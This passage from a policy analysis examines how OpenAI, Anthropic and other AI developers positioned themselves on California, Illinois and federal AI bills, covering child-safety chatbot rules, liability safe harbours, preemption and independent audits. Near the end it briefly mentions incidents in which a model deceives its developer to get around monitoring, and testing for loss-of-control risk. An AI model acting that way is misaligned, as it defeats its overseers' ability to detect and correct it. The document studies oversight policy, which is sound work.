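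That leaves the prohibitions and the private right to sue. A company might not have been able to meet AB 1064's standard, because a language model generates varied replies to whatever a user types. A developer can make harmful replies rare but would struggle to show that the model was not foreseeably capable of one. A cautious company would have had to exclude everyone under 18, which was Newsom's reason for the veto. SB 1119 lists more than twice as many kinds of conduct but requires only reasonable measures to prevent them, so a company that takes proper precautions can keep its young users. This is probably the most important difference for OpenAI, which wrote in its letter that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information or similar purposes in a given week.

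It is not a complete explanation, however. The June version of SB 1119 already lacked AB 1064's ban, but OpenAI was not among the supporters that committee staff listed for the hearing on 1 July. Several later changes reduced what the bill demanded:

- In June the default for children was to delete conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to let the chatbot remember them. The final text lets companies offer memory to users aged 16 and 17 if they put effective safeguards around it. OpenAI's letter called memory "integral" to its product for teenagers.
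- On 17 August legislators added a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors. They removed it on 28 August.
- Also on 28 August, they dropped punitive damages from private suits and a requirement to send every full audit report to the Attorney General. Companies must now send a summary, and the Attorney General can obtain the report for cause.

LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) shows that the bill was last amended on the day of OpenAI's letter. OpenAI may have settled its position earlier, but the timing suggests that it negotiated over these provisions or waited for them. It probably found the bill acceptable in principle because it contained no ban, and the August changes seem to have led the company to support it.

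Industry associations also softened their opposition, though not as much. Opponents of AB 1064 such as TechNet, CCIA and the California Chamber of Commerce registered as "oppose unless amended" on SB 1119 in July. They objected that prosecutors could obtain punitive damages without proving harm, that "excessively sycophantic" was too subjective a standard, and that nobody could say what would cause severe psychological harm to "a reasonable child". The final text met the first two objections but not the third.

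### What OpenAI accepted

SB 1119 still gives the state and private citizens considerable power over developers. Prosecutors can seek penalties without showing that a child was hurt. The law also prescribes many of the safeguards, whereas SB 53 leaves them to each company. The fines could be larger too. A negligent violation affecting 200 children could cost $1 million, the most SB 53 allows for a single violation. Families can also sue, but only over certain safeguards, and a claim for emotional harm requires serious distress.

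In the letter, OpenAI supported the bill as a whole, but not every provision with equal enthusiasm. O'Leary's list of supported provisions left out the time limits, the penalties and the private right to sue, and she wrote that there would be opportunities "to improve key provisions" during implementation. In *OpenAI supports California’s bill to advance youth AI safety* (2026), published on the day the Assembly passed the bill, O'Leary urged Newsom to sign it.

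This is a better-documented case of support than Meta's and OpenAI's praise for SB 53, which came after Newsom had signed it. It is also hard to reconcile with the graded voluntary-versus-binding explanation. Two years after opposing SB 1047, OpenAI supported a law that also combined audits, a reasonableness standard and enforcement before harm. The graded explanation could hold only if OpenAI's cut-off had moved, or if OpenAI tolerated stricter rules on present harms than on catastrophic ones. The second possibility would reverse the harm-type explanation.

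OpenAI's existing practices explain part of the change. It had recently launched ChatGPT for Teens, with automatic protections, parental controls and age estimation. Its published rules already prohibited its models from engaging romantically with minors, encouraging them to become emotionally dependent, or claiming to be human or sentient, all of which SB 1119 restricts. The company was again supporting a law that would require competitors to do much of what it already did. But OpenAI mentioned no existing independent audits of its child-safety measures in its letter, and the new law would add the risk of lawsuits from families.

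### Did OpenAI have much choice?

A less favourable reading is that OpenAI gave in to lawsuits, a threatened ballot measure and public anger. The Assembly committee's staff described eight cases, six involving ChatGPT, in which a chatbot had allegedly contributed to self-harm, suicide or violence involving teenagers and young adults. OpenAI announced parental controls after Raine's family sued. Forty-two state attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, in December 2025 about harmful chatbot conversations with children and asked the companies to allow independent audits.

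The political timing supports the same conclusion. When Newsom vetoed AB 1064, he promised to work on another bill the following year, so OpenAI had reason to expect new rules whatever it did. Common Sense Media had its own ballot proposal, and California's legislature generally cannot amend a voter-approved law unless that law allows it. By joining forces with Common Sense Media, OpenAI reduced the risk of being stuck with rules it had no part in writing. SB 1119 then passed the Senate 39 to 0 in May, three months before OpenAI's letter. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, described the bill as broadly supported, "even by tech juggernaut OpenAI". By late August, OpenAI was unlikely to defeat the bill but had a good chance of influencing its final wording.

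Pressure alone does not explain OpenAI's support for SB 1119, because the company could have stayed neutral. The attorneys general had also written to Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, and none of them were among the bill's registered supporters in July. Character.AI, a companion-chatbot company that also faced lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, responded by barring users under 18. OpenAI wanted to keep its teenage users, so it had more reason than Character.AI to seek a workable rule.

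If pressure was the main cause, OpenAI's support is much better evidence of which binding rules it will accept than of which it would choose. The same caution applies to its request for California to strengthen SB 53, made a week before the SB 1119 letter and after the Hugging Face hack. In both cases, OpenAI moved towards binding rules after a publicised failure of its own products. OpenAI did support AB 3211 without a comparable scandal, but that was the least demanding of the three California bills on present harms.

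## Do OpenAI and Anthropic divide over liability instead?

In April 2026, OpenAI supported and Anthropic opposed SB 3444, an Illinois bill that would have protected developers from liability for some of the worst harms their models could cause. Both companies were responding to the same bill at the same time, so differences in place, date or type of harm cannot explain their disagreement. Perhaps developers divide over liability after harm occurs, rather than over whether rules are binding.

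### What SB 3444 would have done

Senator Bill Cunningham filed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* in the Illinois General Assembly on 4 February. Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify for this protection, it would have to publish a safety protocol, follow the protocol before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report at release.

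The bill defined critical harm much as New York's original RAISE bill did, with the same thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million worth of computing power.

Suppose a terrorist used a model to make a biological weapon and killed 200 people. In an ordinary negligence claim, the families would try to show that the developer had failed to take reasonable care, for example by releasing the model after inadequate tests. Under SB 3444, if the developer had met the publication conditions, the families would have had to prove intent or recklessness instead. Recklessness generally means knowing of a serious risk and disregarding it. This protection applied only when the damage was very large, so if the weapon had killed 50 people and harmed nobody else, the families could have sued for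 negligence as usual.

The conditions were easy to meet. The protocol had to include only a "high-level summary" of the company's tests, risk thresholds, safeguards and related practices, and the bill set no minimum standard for any of them. A developer could skip publication if it did not reasonably foresee that the new model would differ materially in capabilities or risks from one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

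A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements of the European code of practice, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. Lehane had asked California to recognise two very similar routes in August 2025, but in Illinois they would also have protected the developer from lawsuits. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the code, and CSIS notes that they also had federal testing agreements, so both would probably have qualified quickly.

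Under SB 3444, a developer that published nothing would have lost the liability protection but broken no rule, so the bill did not impose a disclosure duty in the usual sense. It did prohibit false statements to the Attorney General about a federal agreement, but it set no penalty for them.

### Why the companies disagreed

SB 3444 was "an initiative of OpenAI", according to *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026), a report on a 9 April hearing. According to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), OpenAI said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. The company also hoped that state laws would inform a national framework.

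Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of US state and local government relations, told Munis that transparency legislation should make companies accountable and "not provide a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". "All liability" was an exaggeration, since the bill would have left developers liable for reckless conduct and smaller harms. But it would have stopped victims of a catastrophe from suing for negligence, probably the easiest claim for them to prove.

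Experts told Munis that the bill was unlikely to pass, so Anthropic risked little by opposing it. But Anthropic opposed a limit on its own liability, which is better evidence of its views than opposing a bill that benefited only its competitors would be.

OpenAI retreated in May, when its employee Caitlin Niedermeyer wrote in testimony to the Illinois Senate, "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach and a path towards national standards. She added that the company had been "silent" on the safe harbour and that some people had mistaken this for an endorsement.

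That explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's text. The safe harbour was the main provision of SB 3444, and the protocol and transparency report were conditions for getting it. Without it, the bill would have required almost nothing. The European and federal routes may have helped align the rules, but they also led to protection from liability. OpenAI's retreat is better evidence of what it was willing to defend in public by May than of what it had wanted in February.

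SB 3444 never left committee. The Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

### The case for a safe harbour

There are better arguments for a safe harbour than the ones OpenAI made in Illinois. One is that it rewards companies for precautions that legislators cannot or will not require. CSIS reports that a federal executive order in June 2026 established only a voluntary system for giving the government access to models before release. Protection from lawsuits could persuade a reluctant developer to join such a system and to let the government publish information from its evaluations. Offering that protection to OpenAI or Anthropic would have achieved little, because they were already cooperating.

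Another argument is that liability is unpredictable. Courts have no settled standard of reasonable care for frontier models, and after a disaster almost any precaution may look inadequate. A developer that fears this might delay or withhold a useful model. Anthropic argued against prescriptive standards in 2024 because nobody yet knew what good practice was. The same reasoning counts against making a company pay for a reasonable guess that turned out to be wrong. A negligence standard already allows for reasonable mistakes, but a company can't be sure in advance which ones a court will excuse.

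SB 3444 gave developers much more than predictability. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law typically assigns responsibility for highly dangerous activities regardless of a company's state of mind. On that view, even a negligence standard would be lenient, and the bill required victims to prove more than negligence. Gabriel Weil of Touro University said that developers would get "near total protection" in exchange for a very weak requirement. Weil is not neutral, since he has worked with legislators in other states on bills to increase developers' liability, but the bill's text supports his description.

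A safe harbour also removes the consequences that make other promises credible. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made this point when it reviewed one frontier developer's policy blueprint, which included liability for severe harms with no blanket safe harbour. The institute thought this liability would give force to the developer's other obligations, but that legislators would still have to turn a single principle into a workable standard. SB 3444, by contrast, would have protected a company that wrote a weak plan and followed it. Anthropic's 2024 proposal had relied on liability to discourage such plans.

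These objections apply less to a narrower safe harbour. A law could require an independent audit of a developer's safeguards before giving it any protection, or treat compliance as evidence, but not proof, of reasonable care. SB 3444 contained neither provision.

### The bill Anthropic supported and the one that passed

In April, Anthropic was supporting SB 3261, a bill by Senator Mary Edly-Allen. Legislators could have passed both this bill and OpenAI's, although Munis described them as rivals. SB 3261 regulated what developers did before harm occurred and did not affect claims for damages. Its text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, created no liability claim for a child's severe emotional distress, injury or death, although Munis wrote that developers "would be held liable" if a model caused them. It required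 companies to plan for these risks and to report deaths and bodily injuries to the Attorney General, who could seek civil penalties for violations.

Its rules on catastrophic risk went well beyond those of California's SB 53. A large frontier developer had to put appropriate safeguards in place and write a plan that would prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk if carried out successfully. It could not use or deploy a model if doing so would pose such a risk. New York's RAISE Act had similar provisions until Governor Hochul had them removed.

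Anthropic's support for SB 3261 is a problem for the graded voluntary-versus-binding explanation, which depends on the company's cut-off staying fixed. The bill would have let the state penalise a developer for an inadequate plan before any harm occurred, a power Anthropic had opposed in July 2024. The company backed the bill about 20 months after Amodei forecast that prescriptive rules could make sense in as little as two to three years, so its earlier objection may have been partly about timing. But Anthropic was supporting the bill as a whole at an early stage, and Munis quotes no comment from the company on the release ban.

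FastDemocracy's *SB 3261* (2026) lists the bill as still in the Senate on 15 May, a week before a deadline. By then attention had moved to SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed. Transformer describes SB 315 as a later form of SB 3261, but the enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, is closer to SB 53. It has no child-safety provisions, no release ban and no requirement that a plan be good enough to prevent unreasonable risk.

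Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. From 2028 each company must publish and comply with a safety framework covering the same ten topics California requires, and hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings.

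The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The audit and its publication make it harder for a company to break its promises unnoticed, but they do not strengthen the promises, because the auditor checks the company against a framework the company wrote. SB 3261 would also have required the auditor to identify parts of the plan that were too unclear to check.

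| | SB 3444 | SB 3261 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | A condition for protection from liability | Mandatory, and good enough to prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk | Mandatory, but the developer decides how strict it is |
| Independent audit | None | Yearly | Yearly from 2028 |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | None | Yes | None |
| Maximum penalty for large frontier developers | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
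| Victims' claims after a catastrophe | No negligence claim if the developer met the conditions | No change | No new right to sue; existing rights remain |
| OpenAI | Supported the bill, then disavowed the safe harbour | No reported position | Supported |
| Anthropic | Opposed | Supported | Supported |
| Outcome | Never left committee | Still in the Senate in mid-May | Law since July 2026 |

SB 315 deals with liability in two clauses. The first creates no private right of action, so a victim cannot sue merely because a developer failed to publish a framework or hire an auditor. The second preserves rights and remedies under existing law, including negligence claims. A published audit that described serious deviations could help a victim show that the developer had been careless.

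Legislators added the clause on private suits late. The Daily Herald listed it among amendments made after Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state emergency agency and the advocacy group Secure AI raised concerns, but did not report who had asked for the clause.

Others in the industry opposed SB 315, including technology trade associations and the American Innovators Network, a group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) likewise described a "fierce tech lobby" that did not include OpenAI or Anthropic. Transformer took the two companies' endorsements as a sign that they did not expect compliance to be onerous. That is plausible, but the bill did add audits, which legislators in California and New York had dropped.

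### Does liability predict their positions better?

If developers divided strictly over voluntary versus binding rules, they would be expected to welcome SB 3444, which imposed almost no duties on them. OpenAI welcomed it, but Anthropic did not. The companies disagreed over whether publishing a safety plan and following it should protect a developer in court. Describing one company as for binding law and the other as against it would be misleading, because the bill's safe harbour would itself have been a law binding courts and victims.

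Anthropic has been fairly consistent on liability. In 2024 it preferred liability after harm occurs to enforcement beforehand, and in April 2026 it opposed the Illinois safe harbour. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) wrote that complying with a federal regime should not by itself give a developer immunity, a safe harbour or "a presumption against liability" under state law. This position rules out some weaker protections as well as full immunity. However, Anthropic has not made new liability a condition of its support for legislation. It endorsed SB 53 and SB 315, neither of which lets victims sue over a defective safety plan.

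OpenAI's record is harder to explain by liability alone. It opposed SB 1047, whose most controversial provision, according to Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*, was liability for catastrophic harm. But in its letter, OpenAI mainly argued that catastrophic risk was a federal matter. In July 2026, Lehane argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that federal testing could prevent harm "rather than relying primarily on accountability afterward". This is nearly the reverse of Anthropic's preference in 2024. But Lehane was arguing about what to rely on most, and did not propose abolishing liability. OpenAI had also endorsed SB 315, which left negligence claims intact, and in August it supported SB 1119, which lets families sue over some failures to protect children. If OpenAI were determined to avoid liability, it would have had good reason to stay neutral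 on both bills.

Liability also doesn't explain the companies' earlier split over SB 53, which created no new liability for damage. Anthropic endorsed that bill, while OpenAI asked California for another way to comply. Liability better explains their disagreement over SB 3444, but OpenAI disavowed the safe harbour within about five weeks of the April hearing, so that disagreement is weak evidence for a general rule.

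There is little evidence about other developers. Neither Cutinello nor Munis reports a position on SB 3444 from Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI. At the April hearing, however, the Software and Information Industry Association objected to SB 2502, a separate bill that would have defined AI as a product. Bethany Abbate, the association's director of AI policy, argued that liability for the ideas AI systems produce would violate the First Amendment. The bill's sponsor had defended it mainly by citing present harms, such as bias in hiring, housing and lending. Resistance to liability in the wider industry therefore extends beyond catastrophic harms.

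## Do developers object to binding rules, or only to state rules?

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, arguing mainly that catastrophic risk was a federal matter, and developers have since made the same argument about state AI laws in general. Perhaps they object only to state rules. If so, they should support binding federal rules when legislators offer them, and they should not ask Congress to preempt state laws without replacing them with a binding federal standard. A company that asks for preemption without a binding replacement is objecting to binding rules in general.

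The objection to a "patchwork" of state laws has some merit. A developer can comply with laws that differ only in strictness by following the strictest, but that doesn't work if the laws conflict, and it would struggle to train a different model for each state. But the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois closely resemble one another, so for catastrophic risk the patchwork is still mostly a prediction. Companies often cite the number of bills as evidence for it. Joel Kaplan of Meta said in Axios' *Inside the AI race*, a sponsored interview, that legislators had introduced about 1,100 in 2025. Most bills never become law, so such counts exaggerate the problem.

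### What developers asked for in March 2025

In February 2025 the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy invited comments on a planned AI Action Plan. *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that it received more than 8,000. President Trump had already rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, and the administration said it wanted to avoid burdensome requirements, so companies had little reason to hide that they wanted fewer rules.

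In OpenAI's filing of 13 March, Lehane (2025) proposed that developers work with the Commerce Department "on a purely voluntary and optional basis", so that the government could test models and learn about their risks. In return, participating companies would get classified intelligence about threats, protection from liability, and an easier route to government contracts. The protection would include preemption of state rules on "frontier model security", and Lehane gave the vetoed SB 1047 as an example. In an interview quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), Lehane said that the US AI Safety Institute could be the companies' main point of contact.

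In *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, Meyer (2025) concluded that OpenAI did not want federal legislation, and pointed out that most leading developers had already volunteered for such testing under President Biden. The conclusion about legislation is nearly right, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that preemption "will require an act of Congress", so it wanted a federal law that would remove state duties without adding federal ones. Elsewhere in the filing it endorsed "common-sense technical standards" and accountability for developers that ignored them, but its preemption proposal included neither.

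Google also asked for preemption, but wanted a federal framework along with it. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) called for "a unified national framework for frontier AI models" focused on national security, but named no duty for developers. Google wanted regulators to rely on existing rules for each sector and to intervene "only where demonstrably necessary". Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* quoted its further request that developers not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users". Google's framework could have been binding, but a law within these limits would have required little of a frontier developer.

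Meta warned that fragmented state rules would raise costs, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. It also urged the government to resist pressure to regulate or restrict open models, which would rule out federal laws as well as state ones.

Microsoft asked for stronger protections against AI fraud, and the summary in Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) mentions no request from the company for federal preemption of state laws. IBM did ask for preemption, and TechNet wanted a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models "until national standards are adopted". TechNet's request comes closest to an objection only to state rules, because the moratorium would have ended once a federal standard was adopted. But TechNet also suggested that new rules should build on voluntary standards, and it encouraged an "incremental"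 approach to rulemaking.

Of these developers, only Anthropic raised the possibility of a federal mandate on catastrophic risk. In its filing of 6 March, Anthropic (2025) wrote that if there was evidence that AI systems posed critical national security risks, developers "should be required" to test for them. It wanted the government to first build the capacity to gather and weigh that evidence, so it was not asking for an immediate mandate. Lima-Strong's summary of the company's requests does not include preemption.

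The requests for preemption are also evidence against the view that developers divide over the type of harm. OpenAI, Google and TechNet all concentrated on state laws about frontier models, which mostly deal with catastrophic risk. A company that mainly resisted rules on present harms would have sought relief from laws on deepfakes or discrimination first. OpenAI's complaint about "781 and counting" state bills weakens this evidence, because that figure covered AI legislation of every kind.

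### The moratorium on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a much broader proposal, to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The proposal covered laws that would "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but exempted those that helped AI spread. States had by then enacted dozens of laws against deepfakes, algorithmic discrimination and other present harms, but no frontier-safety laws.

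Senators could not adopt the House's text as written because the Senate's Byrd Rule bars budget bills from containing provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget. Senator Ted Cruz therefore turned the ban into a condition that states had to meet to get additional federal money for broadband. After Senator Marsha Blackburn objected that the ban would undermine protections for children and privacy, Cruz agreed with her to shorten it to five years and exempt some state laws, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. The amount of money at stake was disputed. Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025) put it at a proposed $500 million, while Senator Maria Cantwell had argued that an earlier draft put $42 billion at risk, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate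 Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

The deal collapsed during an all-night session. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the provision, and even Cruz voted to strike it. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had opposed the moratorium.

Some of the largest developers supported the moratorium. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) called it a top priority for Meta and for venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz. It quoted Fred Humphries, a Microsoft vice-president, warning of "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security". But companies mostly lobbied through trade associations. INCOMPAS, whose members include Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google, lobbied for the ten-year version, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State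 AI Rules*. None of the four would comment to the Financial Times, according to AppleInsider's *Meta, Amazon, and more want 10 year ban on states regulating AI*. The evidence is therefore fairly good for Meta and Microsoft and weaker for Google. OpenAI supported preemption in 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025), but that does not show that it backed this particular text. The institute found no position for xAI.

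The moratorium would have displaced state law without creating any federal duty, so a company that backed it fails the second part of the test. Its supporters' one reasonable defence is that the Byrd Rule would probably have kept a federal safety standard out of the same bill, so a company that sincerely wanted one might have hoped that Congress would pass it later. But the moratorium had a fixed term, whereas TechNet's version in March would have lasted only until national standards arrived. With state laws frozen for up to ten years, the industry would also have had less reason to help Congress write a federal law.

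Anthropic opposed the moratorium. In a New York Times article in June, Dario Amodei called it "far too blunt an instrument" and warned that without a federal plan it would produce "the worst of both worlds", according to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*. He wanted a federal law requiring developers to adopt and publish policies for testing their models and reducing the risks. States could pass similarly narrow laws in the meantime, which the federal standard could then supersede.

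Anthropic accepted preemption in principle, but only in exchange for a binding standard, which is almost exactly how a company would behave if it objected only to a patchwork of state laws. The Future of Life Institute thought this departed from the company's position in September, when it endorsed SB 53 while writing that federal rules would be better. But Amodei had already proposed in June that federal law should eventually take over, so the change was smaller than the institute suggests. Anthropic also did not object to state rules as such, since it supported SB 53 and later SB 315.

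After Congress rejected the moratorium, President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that it considered onerous and to make some broadband funding conditional on states not having them. The order called for a legislative proposal to preempt state AI laws, with an exception for child safety. It could not repeal a state law, for the reason OpenAI had given in its March footnote. The order is evidence of the administration's views, not of any developer's.

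### Campaign money

Developers, their executives and their investors have also spent money on elections, where preemption became one of the main issues. But an executive's personal donation is not a company position.

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot give money to candidates. It launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, and it favours a national framework over separate state laws. It advertised against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Its largest backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave personally. Neither donation counts as a position of OpenAI, but press reports also linked OpenAI's Chris Lehane to the group's creation, so the group is not entirely separate from the company.

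Meta used company money to fund two super PACs that it announced in August and September 2025, one for California and one for state elections elsewhere. It reportedly committed tens of millions of dollars to each. This is direct evidence that Meta wanted to influence state regulation.

Anthropic also used company money, but on the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and opposes preemption unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. Amodei had taken a similar position the previous June. The gift was large compared with ordinary lobbying spending. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026 OpenAI spent $1.2 million, its highest quarterly total, and Google spent $3.57 million. Those totals also cover lobbying on subjects such as copyright and cloud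 computing.

A large donation is more convincing than a statement because it costs more, but a donor who spends money against state regulation may want a binding federal law or no law at all. Anthropic's gift is easier to interpret because the group that received it made its acceptance of preemption depend on what Congress offered in return.

### "Reverse federalism"

By July 2026 OpenAI had changed its approach to the states. In the new approach, which Lehane called "reverse federalism", states pass laws that mirror one another and so create "a de facto national standard", which Congress can later adopt. He credited California with the basic disclosure rules, New York with showing that another state could adopt them, and Illinois with adding independent audits.

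OpenAI wanted states to keep to common elements: published safety frameworks and risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and audits. Lehane accepted that legislators sometimes had to add other provisions to win votes, but warned against "policy creep". OpenAI thought federal experts, not states, should manage major national security risks and conduct highly technical reviews of models. It thought states could still experiment with youth protection, electricity and environmental policy, and AI education.

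OpenAI still wanted a single national standard, as it had in March 2025, and still wanted to keep states from judging the safety of frontier models themselves. But it had moved from trying to prevent state frontier-safety laws to trying to make them alike. It had good reason to change its method, because the Senate had rejected the moratorium almost unanimously and three large states had already passed such laws.

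The content of the standard had also changed, which matters more for the test. In 2025 OpenAI had offered purely voluntary cooperation in return for preemption. It now wrote that companies developing the most capable systems "should meet clear requirements", including audits, incident reporting, strong security standards and whistleblower protections. OpenAI had come to accept some binding duties, provided they were uniform and left model testing to the federal government.

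Matching laws also risk limiting how strict state rules can be. If every state copies the same three elements, none can try a release ban or a required level of safety. Bores had made a similar complaint about the industry's use of SB 53. But OpenAI was evidently willing to give up uniformity when it wanted a particular rule badly enough. Five weeks after Lehane's post, it asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, which was not one of the common elements.

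In his post, Lehane left states more freedom to regulate present harms than catastrophic risk, as OpenAI did in its 2024 letter on SB 1047. This again counts against the explanation that developers divide over the type of harm.

### What Congress offered in 2026

The first part of the test depends on how developers respond to binding federal rules. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Unlike the moratorium, the draft combined preemption with a federal standard.

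| | House moratorium, May 2025 | Senate version, July 2025 | Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ten years | Five years | Three years |
| State laws affected | Most laws restricting AI models, AI systems or automated decisions | Similar, with exemptions for some state laws | Laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models |
| Effect on states | Ban on enforcement | Condition for a share of extra broadband funding | Ban on passing, keeping or enforcing such laws |
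| New federal duties for frontier developers | None | None | Safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and independent audits |

The draft would displace the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, a California law that requires summaries of training data, and part of another California law on watermarking. Trahan's office said the draft "federalized" the three safety laws, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the text does not distinguish this from preemption. State attorneys general could enforce the federal rules instead of their states' own rules.

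State laws on the use and deployment of AI would remain in force, as would general laws such as those on negligence. The Future of Privacy Forum expected most uncertainty where a state law covered both development and deployment. A rule about how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably stand, but one that forced a developer to train or test its model differently might not, even if it was meant to protect children. Much of California's SB 1119 concerns how chatbots treat young users after release, so it looks more likely to stand than SB 53, though a court might have to decide about particular provisions.

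The federal duties would be stricter in several respects than the state ones they replaced. Licensed auditors would begin work within a year of enactment and return every six months. They would assess whether a developer's precautions against catastrophic risk were adequate, whereas under SB 315 the auditor checks compliance with a framework that the developer wrote. The federal draft would also let federal and state attorneys general seek injunctions, and an incident would not have to cause actual harm to be reportable. But the draft leaves out incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, and it gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, compared with 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

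OpenAI called the federal draft "a productive step forward" with many provisions "worthy of support", but stopped short of endorsing it, and the sponsors had not yet formally introduced a bill. The draft would let an outside auditor judge the company's safeguards. In 2024 OpenAI had opposed a California bill with audits and injunctions, so its warm response to the federal draft is consistent with an objection to state rules. It is equally consistent with OpenAI having become more willing to accept binding rules of any kind, since by then it had also endorsed SB 315.

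Safety groups objected to the draft even though it offered a binding standard. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation and helped found Public First, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the current floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling". He argued that states had protected people from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft for addressing catastrophic risk but thought it was too weak to justify preemption.

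Trahan's later FRONTIER Act would leave stronger state laws in place, so it is a better test of whether developers want binding federal rules for their own sake or mainly to get rid of state ones.

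## Do developers that ask for mandatory rules accept a power to block models?

Anthropic accepts a power to block models in principle, but the federal bill it drafted in 2026 would have made that power hard to use. OpenAI also asked for mandatory federal rules that year, but did not say who besides the company itself should be able to stop a release.

A power to block models is a harder test of developers' support for mandatory rules than the duties in most earlier bills, which could write existing practice into law. At the Seoul summit, developers promised to hold back models that they could not make safe enough, but each company decides for itself when that promise applies, and a blocking law would give that decision to someone else.

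### What Anthropic proposed in June

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei called for "more serious and binding regulation of AI". He compared frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration regulates, and wrote that the release of a model that failed high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety". He explained that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so early legislation might have missed the most important ones. He thought Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find serious software vulnerabilities at scale, had since settled that question for cybersecurity.

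Amodei was now asking for prescriptive rules, about 22 months after saying they might soon make sense. This again suggests that Anthropic objected to such rules in SB 1047 partly because of their timing.

Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework with the essay. The framework would apply to developers that use more than 10^25 operations to train a model and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic wanted these companies to test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. They would also have to publish a risk report every six months, certify each year that they had followed their safety frameworks, and protect their models against theft. Fines would rise with repeated violations and with a company's global revenue, whereas SB 53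 caps them at a fixed amount.

Developers would run the first tests themselves. Within six months after the law was enacted, each would also have to hire an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, examine the most capable models and publish an opinion on whether the company had judged the risk correctly. Anthropic acknowledged that companies might look for a lenient evaluator. It suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases, and thought a government agency might eventually do the evaluations itself.

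The framework set out options that included blocking models. An agency could act if a developer had not completed its reports, if the evaluator was not independent or qualified or had too little time or access, or if the assessments found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then fine the developer, forbid further releases until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

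Anthropic also listed ways to limit the power. Legislators could require the agency to go to court for each remedy, perhaps allowing temporary emergency measures that would expire unless a court upheld them. They could also bar the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. This second limit would be serious, because the agency could do little if a qualified evaluator looked carefully but wrongly cleared a dangerous model.

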